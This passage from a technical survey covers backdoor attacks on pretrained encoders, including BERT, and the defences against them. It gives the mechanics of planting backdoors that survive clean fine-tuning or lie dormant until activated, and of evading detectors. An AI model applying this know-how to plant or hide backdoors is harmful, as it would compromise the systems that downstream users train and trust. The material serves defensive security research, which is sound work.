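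Data poisoning has a weaker effect partly because the attacker contributes only a small share of the images, while the rest continue to train the encoder to represent ordinary content. BadEncoder, by contrast, applies L₀ to every image in every step. The contrastive loss also partly counteracts data poisoning because it treats two different poisoned images in a batch as unrelated and pushes their embeddings apart, while the attacker wants the shared trigger to bring them together.

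### When the attacker does not know the task

In NeuBA, and in POR for language encoders, the attacker trains the encoder to map any input containing the trigger to nearly the same fixed vector v. Unlike the attacks described so far, these do not begin with a target class. The user's own classification head determines which label v receives.

Suppose v = (1, −1), and two users each train a simple head that computes w·v + b and outputs "yes" if the result is positive. The first head detects favourable reviews and has w = (2, 0.5) and b = 0.1. Its score for v is 1.6, so every triggered review is classified as favourable. The second head detects spam and has w = (−1, 1) and b = 0.2. Its score for v is −1.8, so every triggered message is classified as legitimate. The attacker knew nothing about either task, but can find out which label the trigger produces by submitting a triggered input and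 checking the output.

An attacker who wants the opposite label can tie a second trigger to −v. The scores become −1.4 and 2.2, and both answers change. With this kind of head, v and −v receive opposite labels whenever |w·v| > |b|. With more classes or a more complicated head, the attacker might find that none of the planted vectors receives the desired label.

These attacks fit the definition if t can be whatever label the head gives v. BadEncoder also depends on the head, as the misclassified truck photographs showed, but its attacker tries to make the label predictable by choosing a suitable reference. Letting the head determine t makes the ASR easier to inflate. If a tester names the most common label as the target after seeing the predictions, the ordinary ASR has the highest possible floor. The tester should therefore choose the label on one set of inputs and measure the flip rate on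 another.

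## Why fine-tuning on clean data may leave a backdoor in place

Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on something new, an effect that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This suggests that a user with clean data has little to fear from a backdoored encoder. The data contain no triggers, so nothing in the training rewards the backdoor, and the weights that carry it should gradually change into something else. The argument depends on three premises:

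- training changes the parameters that carry the backdoor,
- clean data produce a gradient that weakens it, and
- training lasts long enough, with large enough steps, to remove it.

If any of these is false, the backdoor may persist, meaning that it survives later training on clean data.

### A new head on a frozen encoder

Head-only fine-tuning trains a new head but leaves the encoder's weights as the attacker set them. A short calculation gives the conditions under which no head that recognises the target class can undo the attack.

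Let r be a picture of the target class t, such as BadEncoder's reference image. For an embedding e, the head gives each class k a score zₖ(e), called a logit, and picks the class with the highest one. Suppose that

- the head classifies r correctly with margin m, so the logit for t exceeds every other logit by at least m,
- the triggered image's embedding is close to the reference's, with ‖g(T(x)) − g(r)‖ ≤ ε, and
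- the difference between two logits is L-Lipschitz, which means that it changes by at most L times the distance moved in the embedding space.

Moving from the reference to the triggered image then reduces the target's lead over any class k by at most Lε:

zₜ(g(T(x))) − zₖ(g(T(x))) ≥ m − Lε

If Lε is less than m, the lead stays positive and the triggered image receives the label t, whatever it shows.

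In the earlier two-dimensional example, a truck had the embedding (1, 0), and a backdoored encoder moved a triggered cat to about (0.95, 0.31), so ε is about 0.31. Suppose the user's head scores trucks with 2e₁ and cats with 2e₂. The truck's margin is 2, and L is the length of the vector (2, −2), or 2.83. Lε is then 0.89, so the triggered cat's truck score must exceed its cat score by at least 2 − 0.89 = 1.11. The actual difference is 1.28. The clean encoder put the triggered cat at (0.10, 0.99), which makes Lε 3.78. This is larger than the margin, so the bound no longer guarantees a truck label, and the head correctly answers "cat".

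Training the head for longer does not necessarily weaken the backdoor. Doubling all the head's weights doubles both m and L, so the ratio m/L stays the same. No decision boundary is closer to the reference than m/L, so any triggered image that lands within that distance receives the target label. Images farther away may receive it too. A head that separates the classes well tends to keep its boundaries away from typical target images, so the attack can succeed with triggered images that land farther from the reference.

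In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) ran an early test of whether a backdoor passes through transfer learning. They trained a backdoored network on US traffic signs so that it misclassified triggered signs at random. They then kept the convolutional layers, which extract the features, and retrained the remaining layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly but only 61.6% of triggered ones. A comparison network built from an untampered US model scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger therefore lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points in the network built from the backdoored model and by 2.5 in the comparison network.

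This was a weak form of persistence. In the original US network, the trigger had reduced accuracy to 1.3%. Gu and colleagues had trained that network to mislabel triggered signs, but not to place them near a particular class in the embedding space. Amplifying the neurons that responded to the trigger strengthened the inherited effect, lowering accuracy on triggered signs to 30.8%. But it also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs to 59.4%, which a user might well notice.

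The Latent Backdoor attack, from *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019), targets the features directly. It makes triggered images produce nearly the same output at an internal layer as pictures of the target class, which the released model does not need to contain. For example, an attacker could publish a celebrity face recogniser with a backdoor that targets an employee of some company. The backdoor has no effect until the company adapts the model to its own staff and adds the employee as a class. Yao and colleagues prove in words, by much the same reasoning as the calculation above, that triggered images then get the target's label if the user freezes the poisoned layers.

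The attack succeeded between 96.6% and 100% of the time on digits, traffic signs, faces and irises. When the attacker had only one picture of the target, the success rate averaged 46.6% on digits and 92.4% on faces. The backdoor had little effect on clean accuracy in three of the four tasks, but on faces the backdoored model's accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 97.4% for a clean model.

Latent Backdoor relies on the user not training the poisoned layers, which the attacker can influence because whoever publishes a model usually recommends which layers to freeze. When Yao and colleagues planted a backdoor at the 14th of 16 layers in the face recogniser, training any earlier layer reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0%. But clean accuracy also fell as they trained more layers on the same small dataset, so a user with few images has a good reason to follow the attacker's advice. An attacker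 could also try planting the backdoor in an earlier layer. Yao and colleagues tried this, and the optimisation often failed to converge, though they think more data and computing power might solve the problem.

### A feature that only the trigger activates

Clean data does not necessarily change every parameter, even when users train the whole network. A backdoor may therefore survive, although the fall to 0% seems to support the forgetting argument for these users.

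Suppose the encoder contains a unit h that detects the trigger. Its output is positive when the trigger is present and zero otherwise. The next layer multiplies this output by a weight w and adds the result to some quantity u. By the chain rule, the gradient of the training loss ℓ with respect to w is

∂ℓ/∂w = (∂ℓ/∂u) × h(x)

On a clean image, the detector's output h(x) is zero, so the gradient for its outgoing weights is also zero, however badly the model classifies the image. If h is a ReLU, a common unit that outputs zero when its input is negative, the weights leading into it also receive no gradient from clean images. In that case, clean data cannot alter the detector or its connection to the next layer.

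The only thing left to reduce w is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. With learning rate η and decay λ, the weight after n steps is (1 − ηλ)ⁿ times its original value. If the learning rate is 0.001, the decay is 0.0001 and training lasts 10,000 steps, this gives

(1 − 0.001 × 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.999

so 99.9% of the weight remains. Halving it would take about 6.9 million steps.

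This result holds for plain gradient descent and for AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient. The original Adam behaves differently if the user adds the decay to the loss as a penalty, because Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size. A weight that receives no other gradient then shrinks by about the full learning rate at every step, so a weight of 1 would be close to zero after about a thousand steps at the same learning rate.

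Real networks contain features of this kind. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the US network that responded only to the trigger. The same neurons responded to it in the Swedish network, which was almost inevitable because its convolutional layers never changed. Language models are an even closer match. They store a vector for each word or word fragment, and fine-tuning normally changes a word's vector through the task loss only when the word occurs in the training text. If the trigger is a rare word, its vector may hardly change even when the user trains the entire model.

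### Why clean training can still overwrite a backdoor

Fine-tuning can disable a backdoor even if it leaves the weights that detect the trigger unchanged. The detector's output passes through later layers that the user's task also needs, and as these layers adapt, the signal may no longer lead to the target class. Earlier layers change too, so the detector may receive a different input and stop responding to the trigger. Clean images can also change the detector itself if it responds to more than the trigger, as many features do. For example, a unit that responds strongly to the trigger and weakly to ordinary stripes can receive a gradient from every striped image.

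Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, describe the combined effect with a single formula. Let L_P be the backdoor's loss, which is low when triggered inputs receive the target label, and let L_FT be the loss on the user's clean data. One small step of fine-tuning changes L_P by approximately

−η ∇L_P · ∇L_FT

When the product of the two gradients is zero, as it is for a weight that only the trigger uses, the step does not change the backdoor. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the product is negative and strengthens it if the product is positive. For example, with η = 0.1 and gradients (1, 2) and (−3, 1), the product is −1 and the backdoor's loss rises by about 0.1. If the second gradient is instead (3, −1), the product is 1 and the loss falls by about 0.1.

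RIPPLe, an attack by Kurita and colleagues, poisons the model while penalising negative inner products between the gradients of the backdoor loss and the fine-tuning loss. A negative product indicates that a small fine-tuning step would weaken the backdoor. The penalty gives limited protection because this estimate is accurate only for small steps and cannot account for everywhere the user's training may take the weights. A stronger version, RIPPLES, also sets the embeddings of rare trigger words in advance, since fine-tuning on clean text will probably leave them almost unchanged.

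Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, point out that earlier attacks compute their loss from the last layer's output and therefore mainly poison the later layers. Fine-tuning changes those layers most, so to protect the backdoor, their attack makes every layer respond to the trigger, including the early ones.

Both teams tested their attacks on BERT, a language model from 2018, which they fine-tuned in full to classify film reviews. Their "label flip rate" is the same as the ASR without the target class. The first two rows of the table come from Kurita and colleagues, and the last from Li, Song and colleagues. The attacker had access to the user's dataset in every case.

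| User's learning rate | Untampered model | Simple poisoned training | RIPPLe | RIPPLES | Layerwise poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 4.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| 0.00005, with smaller batches | 6.3% | 39.5% | 50.5% | 63.1% | not tested |
| 0.0001 | 8.9% | 12.0% | 18.0% | not tested | 56.5% |

Even the simplest attack survived full fine-tuning completely at the lowest learning rate, but at the highest its effect was barely distinguishable from ordinary error. The learning rate evidently matters a great deal, since raising it to 0.00005 on its own cut the attack success rate of RIPPLES from 100% to 65.0%. Adding weight decay had no visible effect, and the rate stayed at 100%.

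Kurita and colleagues therefore suggest fine-tuning at a learning rate close to the point where training becomes unstable, but this doesn't reliably remove the backdoor. On a dataset of toxic comments, RIPPLES still had an ASR of 100% with the higher rate and smaller batches. The trigger can also be a familiar name. Kurita and colleagues used the names of technology companies, which are common in business news, and again reached 100% on film reviews at the default settings. These names are probably rare in film reviews, so clean training would seldom update their vectors.

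Layerwise poisoning survived the highest learning rate much better than RIPPLe did, but Li, Song and colleagues left out the prepared word vectors, so the table does not show whether it would also survive better than RIPPLES. Poisoning the early layers did not always help. On one spam dataset, the layerwise attack reached 81.2%, slightly less than simple poisoned training (82.1%) and RIPPLe (85.2%). When the attacker prepared the model on short film reviews and the user fine-tuned it on IMDB, the layerwise attack reached only 15.0%, compared with 8.6% for an untampered model.

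These percentages may also be out of date for language models. In 2026 tests, Li, Liu and colleagues found that weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models were less effective on modern open models.

### Backdoors that fine-tuning activates

RIPPLe is meant to stop clean training from weakening the backdoor. A dormant backdoor, by contrast, is inactive in the released model and becomes active after clean fine-tuning. Hibernated Backdoor, a 2022 attack by Ning, Li and colleagues, is designed to create one. According to Jin and colleagues, it aligns the gradients of the clean task and the backdoor. This makes the product of the two gradients in Kurita and colleagues' formula positive, so the user's training lowers the backdoor's loss.

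Jin and colleagues' attack, Poison-then-Hide, has three stages. In the first, the attacker looks for a trigger that has little effect on the original model but works on several fine-tuned copies, which stand in for the model the user will train. In the second, the attacker trains the encoder on the user's expected task and the backdoor together, while preserving the encoder's existing abilities. In the third, the attacker suppresses the encoder's response to the trigger so that tests of the released model do not reveal the backdoor.

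The main example is a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. The user fine-tunes the whole model on clean images from RESISC, a collection of aerial and satellite photographs in 45 classes. The attacker's target class is "parking lot". The table shows the ordinary attack success rate (ASR).

| Model | Accuracy on RESISC | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| After poisoning | 92.21% | 99.51% |
| At release | 2.09% | 0.01% |
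| After the user's clean fine-tuning | 92.87% | 87.05% |

In an accurate classifier with 45 classes, a trigger that does nothing would have an ordinary ASR of about 2%, so the final 87.05% cannot be an artefact of the measure. The 0.01% at release does not show that the encoder had stopped responding to the trigger, because the model's accuracy on RESISC was then no better than guessing among the 45 classes. The released model still had an accuracy of 75.58% on ImageNet, so it would have looked like a normal general-purpose encoder to someone who tested it there.

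Hibernated Backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) was only 12.30% on RESISC after fine-tuning. But it nearly matched Poison-then-Hide on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller network, ResNet-18. Hibernated Backdoor's ASR rose from 11.65% at release to 53.81%, and Poison-then-Hide's rose from 7.24% to 54.10%. Poison-then-Hide's advantage therefore depends heavily on the task.

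Jin and colleagues do not claim to know why the backdoor becomes active again. The suppression in the third stage does not seem to be necessary for this, since in a test on SVHN the ASR after fine-tuning was 52.35% without the suppression term and 59.21% with it. Suppression may mainly change how the last layers use the trigger's features, and the user's training may then reconnect those features to the target class. Something similar may happen after a defence is applied, since the backdoor also returned when Jin and colleagues fine-tuned some of the models that defences had seemed to clean.

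Part of the trigger's effect may not depend on the poisoning, because the attacker optimises the trigger on fine-tuned models. But an experiment by Jin and colleagues provides indirect evidence that the poisoning matters. They gave the user clean, correctly labelled versions of images that the attacker had used for poisoning. The flip rate after fine-tuning was 99.64% when the user's data included none of these images and zero when it included all 919. If the trigger worked only as an adversarial example, adding those particular images should have made much less difference. This is also the clearest case in which clean data produced a gradient strong enough to erase the backdoor, but a real user would rarely have the attacker's images. When the user had a quarter or half of them, the results varied too much between runs for the average to be informative.

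### Learning the user's task along with the backdoor

Fine-tuning on clean data could leave a feature in place if only the trigger activates it. Jin and colleagues propose almost the opposite explanation for Poison-then-Hide. They think the backdoor shares features with the user's task, and that fine-tuning preserves those features because the task depends on them.

To test this, they saved copies of the model at different points during poisoning. The model learned the backdoor quickly, with ASR above 90% while accuracy on RESISC was still around 20%. Copies with higher accuracy on the clean task tended to have a higher ASR after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.54. This supports the explanation, but the more accurate copies had generally also trained for longer, which might have made the backdoor more durable in other ways. A linear relationship also leaves about 70% of the variation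 in ASR after fine-tuning unexplained.

An attack can fail even when the model has learned the clean task. Hibernated Backdoor had 68.12% accuracy on RESISC before fine-tuning, yet its attack success rate (ASR) remained low afterwards, and its more accurate copies did slightly worse. The choice of trigger also affects whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning. When Jin and colleagues replaced their optimised trigger with random noise, a wave pattern or the trigger from Latent Backdoor, the poisoned model could still learn to respond to the new trigger, but fine-tuning removed most of the effect.

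A larger clean dataset did not remove the backdoor either. In one test on SVHN, the attacker used 3,000 images and the user fine-tuned on about 200 times as many. The ASR was still 55.29%, with a clean accuracy of 97.59%. When the attacker had 73,000 images and the user's dataset stayed the same, the ASR was 51.79%. These results show no sign of a large clean dataset overwhelming a small poisoned one, as we would expect from the forgetting argument.

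Jin and colleagues also tried LoRA, which keeps the original weight matrices fixed. With a ResNet-18 on SVHN, the ASR was 54.98% and the clean accuracy 96.21%. Full fine-tuning gave nearly the same ASR, so updating the poisoned weights directly made little difference in this case. The LoRA result comes from a single run with one configuration, so it may not hold in other settings.

### When the attacker guesses the wrong task

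To use Poison-then-Hide, an attacker must anticipate the user's kind of task and choose a target class in advance. An attacker who expects a pneumonia detector could collect a small set of public chest X-rays. The attacker's images do not have to come from the user's dataset. Jin and colleagues prepared three encoders with images from RESISC, then fine-tuned them on the aerial photographs of UC Merced, which also include parking lots. The flip rate was 87.46% for ResNet-50, 48.91% for CLIP and 39.74% for DINOv2.

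The attack failed when the fine-tuning images looked too different from those the encoder was prepared for, even though the classes were the same. The house-number classifier with a flip rate of 45.22% came from an encoder that Jin and colleagues had prepared for SVHN and then fine-tuned on SVHN. When they fine-tuned that encoder on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on a plain background, the flip rate was 0.04%. The model still learned the new task, with an accuracy of 99.39%.

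The attack may have failed on MNIST because of the test images rather than the fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues also took the model fine-tuned on SVHN's house numbers and tested it on MNIST's handwritten digits without further training. Its flip rate fell from 45.22% to 1.07%, although it still classified 89.18% of the digits correctly. Changing only the test images therefore accounts for most of the difference between the SVHN and MNIST results. The model fine-tuned on MNIST might still contain a backdoor that responds to the trigger on a house number but not on a handwritten digit. Testing it on house numbers with the trigger would help settle this, provided it could still classify them well enough without the trigger.

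## Detecting and removing a backdoor in an encoder

Clean fine-tuning may leave a backdoor in place or even activate it, so a user with a suspect encoder needs another defence. Papers on defences make three claims that are easy to confuse. A defence may detect a backdoor, which gives the user a reason to reject the encoder but does not change it. It may suppress the backdoor, so that the attack success rate (ASR) is low in tests. Or it may remove the backdoor, so that the ASR stays low even after further training on clean data.

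A low ASR alone does not prove that a defence has removed a backdoor. The encoder released in a Poison-then-Hide attack already has a low ASR, which rises only after clean fine-tuning, and a defence could leave an encoder in much the same state by accident. To test for removal, researchers have to apply the defence, fine-tune the model again on clean data, and then measure the ASR with the attacker's real trigger. If the ASR has gone back up, the backdoor has rebounded. Researchers also need the ASR of an untampered model for comparison.

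Only someone who knows the trigger can run this test, so users have to rely on experiments in which researchers planted the backdoor themselves. These experiments cover only the attacks and kinds of fine-tuning the researchers tried.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion is a search for a pattern that has the same effect as a backdoor trigger. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for classifiers, takes each class in turn and looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign other images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, that class may be the target of a backdoor.

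An encoder has no classes for a backdoor scanner to test. The user could train a classifier on top of the encoder and scan that, but Feng and colleagues found that the scan may miss the backdoor if the classifier's task does not include the attacker's target. They planted a backdoor that targeted the digit 1 in SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Neural Cleanse flags a classifier when its anomaly index is above 2. With the same encoder, the index was 2.18 for a house-number classifier, but only 1.23 for an STL-10 classifier and 1.49 for a traffic-sign classifier.

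Their own method, DECREE, searches the embedding space instead. It relies on the tight clustering of triggered images that attacks such as BadEncoder cause. In a clean encoder, the trigger raised the average cosine similarity only from 0.22 to 0.29. DECREE therefore looks for the smallest patch that gives all images nearly the same embedding. Let p be the patch's pattern and let a be a mask with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, where 1 means that the pattern completely replaces the image. The altered image is

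x′ = (1 − a)·x + a·p

and DECREE minimises the sum of a over all pixels, subject to

average of sim(g(x′ᵢ), g(x′ⱼ)) > 0.99

The detection method flags the encoder if the patch covers less than a tenth of the image. In a 32 × 32 pixel image, a tenth is the area of an opaque patch of about 10 × 10 pixels.

The search needs some clean images but no labels or classification head. The images can be a small part of the pre-training data or come from a different dataset. DECREE flagged 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. For attacks that used a picture as the target, Feng and colleagues included only encoders with an attack success rate of at least 99%, so the results provide little evidence about weaker backdoors of this kind. They also found that DECREE may miss stealthy attacks and triggers that cover the whole image.

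An attacker who knows about DECREE can train the encoder to keep triggered images apart. When Feng and colleagues tried this, the encoder escaped detection, but the ASR fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. They take this drop as a sign that DECREE is robust, though a backdoor that works more than two times in three is still a serious threat. DRUPE, which also spreads out triggered images, lost less of its ASR.

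Detecting a backdoor doesn't necessarily give the user a way to remove it. Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, found that DECREE's reconstructed triggers were good enough to identify backdoored encoders but not to remove the backdoor through training. They think the reconstructions are too poor, partly because embedding similarity guides the search for a trigger less precisely than a target label would.

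### Screening inputs with a decoder

DeDe (Hou, Li and Yao, 2025) checks the images given to the encoder. It uses a decoder, a second network trained on a clean auxiliary dataset to reconstruct images from their embeddings. If a trigger gives a picture of a cat the embedding of a truck, the reconstruction should look little like the cat, and DeDe rejects images with a large mismatch. This only suppresses the backdoor, which remains in the encoder, so the decoder has to keep running for as long as the model is in use.

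Jin and colleagues tested DeDe on ResNet-50 models attacked with Poison-then-Hide. The attack success rate fell from 87.05% to 17.68%, but DeDe also rejected 79% of the clean images. Among the triggered images it accepted, the attack succeeded 95.56% of the time. If the 17.68% counts rejected images as failed attacks, DeDe accepted about 17.68 ÷ 95.56 = 18.5% of the triggered images. It accepted 21.2% of the clean ones, so it did little better than rejecting four images in five at random. For CLIP, the same calculation gives an acceptance rate of 10.6% for triggered images, compared with 11.1% for clean ones.

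### Pruning channels

Fine-pruning, a 2018 method by Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, tries to remove the backdoor from the network. The user runs clean images through the model, disables the channels that respond least, and fine-tunes what remains. Unlabelled images are enough for the pruning, but the fine-tuning needs labels. The method assumes that the backdoor uses separate channels, which stay inactive until the trigger appears.

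If the backdoor shares channels with the user's task, pruning can't damage one without damaging the other. Jin and colleagues pruned a fifth of the channels in the later layers of fine-tuned models. This reduced the ASR from 87.05% to 20.13%, but it also reduced accuracy from 92.87% to 61.69%. The result fits their explanation that Poison-then-Hide relies on features that the task also needs.

Channel Lipschitz pruning needs no data at all. For each channel k, it calculates from the weights an upper bound σₖ on how much the channel's output can change for a given change in its input. Within each layer, it removes every channel for which

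σₖ > μ + u·s

where μ is the mean of the layer's bounds, s is their standard deviation, and the user chooses u. If the bounds average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, setting u = 3 removes channels with a bound above 3.5, and u = 1 removes those above 2.5. A smaller u therefore removes more channels.

Zhang and colleagues found no setting of this pruning method that combined high accuracy with a low ASR. To find out why, they compared each channel's bound with its actual response to the trigger, ‖Fₖ(x) − Fₖ(T(x))‖, where Fₖ is the channel's output. Channels with higher bounds tended to respond more strongly in a classifier trained from scratch on data poisoned with BadNets, but the bound did not reliably predict the response in a DRUPE encoder.

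A channel's bound can differ from its response to the trigger because the bound covers the worst possible change in the input, while the trigger makes one particular change. Suppose one channel multiplies its two inputs by the weights (3, 0) and adds the results, and another does the same with (1, 1). Their bounds are 3 and about 1.41. If the trigger changes the inputs by (0, 1), the output of the first channel stays the same and the output of the second changes by 1. Pruning the channel with the higher bound would therefore remove the first and leave the one that responds to the trigger.

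Zhang and colleagues conclude that DRUPE's trigger acts through more dispersed channels. They compared only one network of each kind, so the method might still work on other encoders.

### Distilling a new encoder

Pruning keeps most of the suspect encoder's weights. Distillation instead trains a new encoder, the student, to reproduce the embeddings that the suspect encoder, the teacher, produces for clean images. The student starts with random weights and its training images don't contain the trigger, so it should learn the teacher's ordinary abilities without the backdoor. Distillation requires clean images, which don't need labels, and enough computing power to train an entire encoder.

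Zhang and colleagues tested this on a DRUPE encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10, using part of the clean pre-training data for the distillation. They then trained a new head for each task. On GTSRB's traffic signs, the ASR fell from 98.10% to 0.17%, but accuracy also fell from 76.39% to 60.85%. On SVHN's house numbers, the ASR fell less, from 92.71% to 57.69%, and accuracy fell from 72.99% to 65.72%.

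Zhang and colleagues suggest that SVHN is harder because its images are noisy, often with extra digits beside the one to classify, and that distillation copies the embeddings of noisy images indiscriminately. This might explain the 50.08% ASR that remained when they distilled with SVHN images. It cannot fully explain the 57.69% ASR, because in that test the student learned from CIFAR-10 images. Some of the trigger's effect may also come from the student's ordinary sensitivity to altered images. Testing the trigger on a student distilled from a clean teacher would help measure this. Even the success on traffic signs doesn't prove that distillation removed the backdoor, since they trained only a new head and did not fine-tune the distilled encoder.

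Han and colleagues designed MIMIC to copy the useful parts of the teacher more selectively. It also trains a student that starts from random weights, using less than 5% of the clean data. An older distillation method uses a copy of the suspect encoder, fine-tuned on clean data, as the teacher. They chose random weights because they found that this copy kept the backdoor and lost accuracy.

MIMIC decides how closely the student should follow each layer by estimating the mutual information between that layer's output X and the final embedding Z:

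I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

Here H(X) measures the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Z) measures the uncertainty left once Z is known. In the encoder that Han and colleagues examined, the estimate rose towards the last layers for clean images but stayed close to zero for triggered ones. MIMIC therefore gives the later layers more weight when it trains the student to respond to the same parts of an image as the teacher. Han and colleagues also prove that mutual information with the final embedding cannot fall from one layer to the next. But the proof applies equally to triggered images, so the argument that this weighting separates clean knowledge from the backdoor depends on the measurements.

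### Training against a reconstructed trigger

A defender who can reconstruct the trigger can add it to clean images and train the model to label them correctly. MARTINI, a 2026 method, does this to make the model resist the reconstructed trigger. The defender needs labeled clean images, and the reconstruction has to resemble the real trigger closely enough that the model learns to resist the real one too.

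*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) combines detection and repair for CLIP. It mainly addresses cases where a company hires an outside provider to adapt CLIP by prompt tuning. The provider leaves both encoders frozen and trains a small extra network that adjusts the text for each class according to the image. Defences that examine only the encoders miss a backdoor in that network. Jindal and colleagues report that their method also detects backdoors in CLIP's encoders.

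CLIP-Inspector searches for a faint change δ to the whole image, rather than a patch. For each candidate class c, it lowers the loss

L(δ) = −average of [ℓ_c(x + δ) − highest ℓ_k(x + δ) among the other classes k]

where ℓ_c(x + δ) is the similarity between the altered image and the text for class c. The search needs access to the model's weights, about 1,000 unlabelled images of unrelated things, and a list of classes that the attacker might have targeted. A class is suspicious if its reconstructed trigger has an unusually high ASR and an unusually low loss. CLIP-Inspector combines the two into a score and, by default, flags the model if the highest score is at least two standard deviations above the average for all classes.

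This default threshold would never flag a model with only two classes, such as "tumour" and "no tumour", because neither score can be two standard deviations above their average. The auditor would have to add other candidate classes, which is possible with CLIP because it can compare an image with any caption. With 50 classes, the threshold may flag clean models. If a clean model's scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would exceed the threshold in about 1 − 0.977⁵⁰ = 69% of models. Real scores may not meet these assumptions. Jindal and colleagues also recommend setting the threshold on known examples where possible.

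CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of 50 models correctly. The experiments covered ten datasets with four attacks each, so if 40 of the models were backdoored and ten were clean, flagging every model would already be right 40 times out of 50. A more informative measure is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. This was 97.3% for CLIP-Inspector and 49.5%, no better than guessing, for an adapted version of Neural Cleanse. However, the auditor's list of candidate targets always included the real one.

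To repair a flagged model, Jindal and colleagues fine-tuned it on images that contained the reconstructed trigger but had correct labels. They report that a couple of steps reduced the attack success rate to below 10%, while accuracy changed by no more than about one percentage point.

### Rebound after a defence

Jin and colleagues tested these approaches on Poison-then-Hide. The table gives the ordinary ASR on RESISC, which would be about 2% for an accurate classifier with no backdoor. Every row except the last uses a ResNet-50. "Released" means the encoder the attacker published, and "adapted" means a model the user had already fine-tuned on clean images.

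| Defence | Model | ASR immediately after the defence | ASR after further clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Released | 0.01% | 87.05% |
| DECREE | Released and adapted | No change; flagged 0 of 10 models | Not applicable |
| DeDe | Adapted | 17.68%, with 79% of clean images rejected | Not reported |
| Fine-pruning | Released | 0.16% | 60.46% |
| Fine-pruning | Adapted | 20.13% | 47.63% |
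| MIMIC, clean reference | Released | 0.33% | 19.93% |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | Released | 3.80% | 47.49% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | Adapted | 0.33% | 6.70% |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | Adapted | 2.89% | 25.06% |
| MARTINI | Unclear | 99.85% | 81.50% |
| CLIP-Inspector | Adapted CLIP | 2.15% | Not reported |

Some of the low ASRs measured immediately after a defence are misleading. An ASR of 0.33% is below the 2% expected without a backdoor, so the model must have failed to recognise most of the real parking lots, the target class. The defence may have damaged the classifier instead of suppressing the backdoor in a working one.

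The last column is more informative because fine-tuning restores the classifier. Further training on clean images raised the accuracy of a fine-pruned adapted model from 61.69% to 92.38%, but it also raised the ASR from 20.13% to 47.63%. The ASR does not clearly rebound in every result. The 6.70% for MIMIC has a 95% confidence interval of ±5.48 points, which includes the 2% expected without a backdoor.

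The MIMIC results also come from an altered version of the method. Han and colleagues copy the suspect encoder's abilities into a network with random weights, while Jin and colleagues use a separate reference encoder, either clean or pruned, to clean the suspect one. If Jin and colleagues started from the suspect encoder's weights, those weights could have retained traces of the backdoor that a random network would not have. The rebound therefore doesn't show that the original MIMIC would fail. The version with a clean reference also has limited practical use, since a user who had a suitable clean encoder could use that one instead.

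MARTINI never suppressed the backdoor, so its 81.50% is not a rebound. It reduced accuracy from 92.21% to 61.97% but left the ASR above 99%, which suggests it reconstructed the wrong trigger. Jin and colleagues say they applied MARTINI to a fine-tuned model, but the starting figures match those of the poisoned model before the attacker hid the backdoor.

Researchers are still unsure why a backdoor returns so readily. Clean training may reconnect trigger features that the defence left in the encoder, as it may when the attacker has suppressed the backdoor. Accuracy and ASR recover together after fine-pruning, which is consistent with this explanation but could also mean that pruning damaged the classifier without weakening the backdoor much. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could check immediately after the defence whether the trigger still moves images towards the target class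 in the embedding space.

CLIP-Inspector did best, flagging all five attacked CLIP models and reducing the ASR to 2.15% with an accuracy of 95.07%. But Jin and colleagues report no further fine-tuning after the repair, so the result shows that the backdoor was suppressed, but not that it was removed. They had to adapt the method from prompt tuning to full fine-tuning, and they describe it as a specialised defence for CLIP. It may have worked well partly because Poison-then-Hide's trigger is a faint change across the whole image, which CLIP-Inspector can represent better than a method that looks for a small patch. Testing the same search on a ResNet-50 would show how much this matters.

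### Stopping the backdoor during pre-training

An honest provider can intervene earlier, while the encoder is still learning from poisoned images. *DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that runs during contrastive pre-training. Like DECREE, it relies on triggered images clustering together, but it looks for the poisoned images themselves.

DIFT measures the distance from each image's embedding to its kth nearest neighbour and selects the images in the most crowded regions. Some clean images also lie close together, so DIFT compares the candidates with ten clean example images from each class. Poisoned images tend to be far from all of these examples. DIFT repeats the search as training continues, keeping only the candidates it selects every time, until the selection stabilizes. It then adds other images with similar embeddings to catch poisoned images the strict search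 missed.

The provider next fine-tunes the encoder on the selected images to push their embeddings apart, then finishes pre-training on the remaining data. The table shows Zhu and colleagues' results for the CTRL attack on encoders trained with SimCLR. Their comparison methods remove suspicious images and retrain the encoder, with or without channel Lipschitz pruning.

| Dataset | No defence | Filtering and retraining | Filtering, retraining and pruning | DIFT |
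|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 47.4% | 13.1% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 35.3% | 0.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | 49.1% | 37.1% | 19.2% | 5.3% |

The 2.0% ASR on CIFAR-10 is below the usual 10% floor, so it presumably excludes images from the target class. DIFT reduced accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 on ImageNet-100. Filtering and retraining did much better with pruning than without it, which suggests that channel Lipschitz pruning can help against some attacks on encoders, although it failed in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

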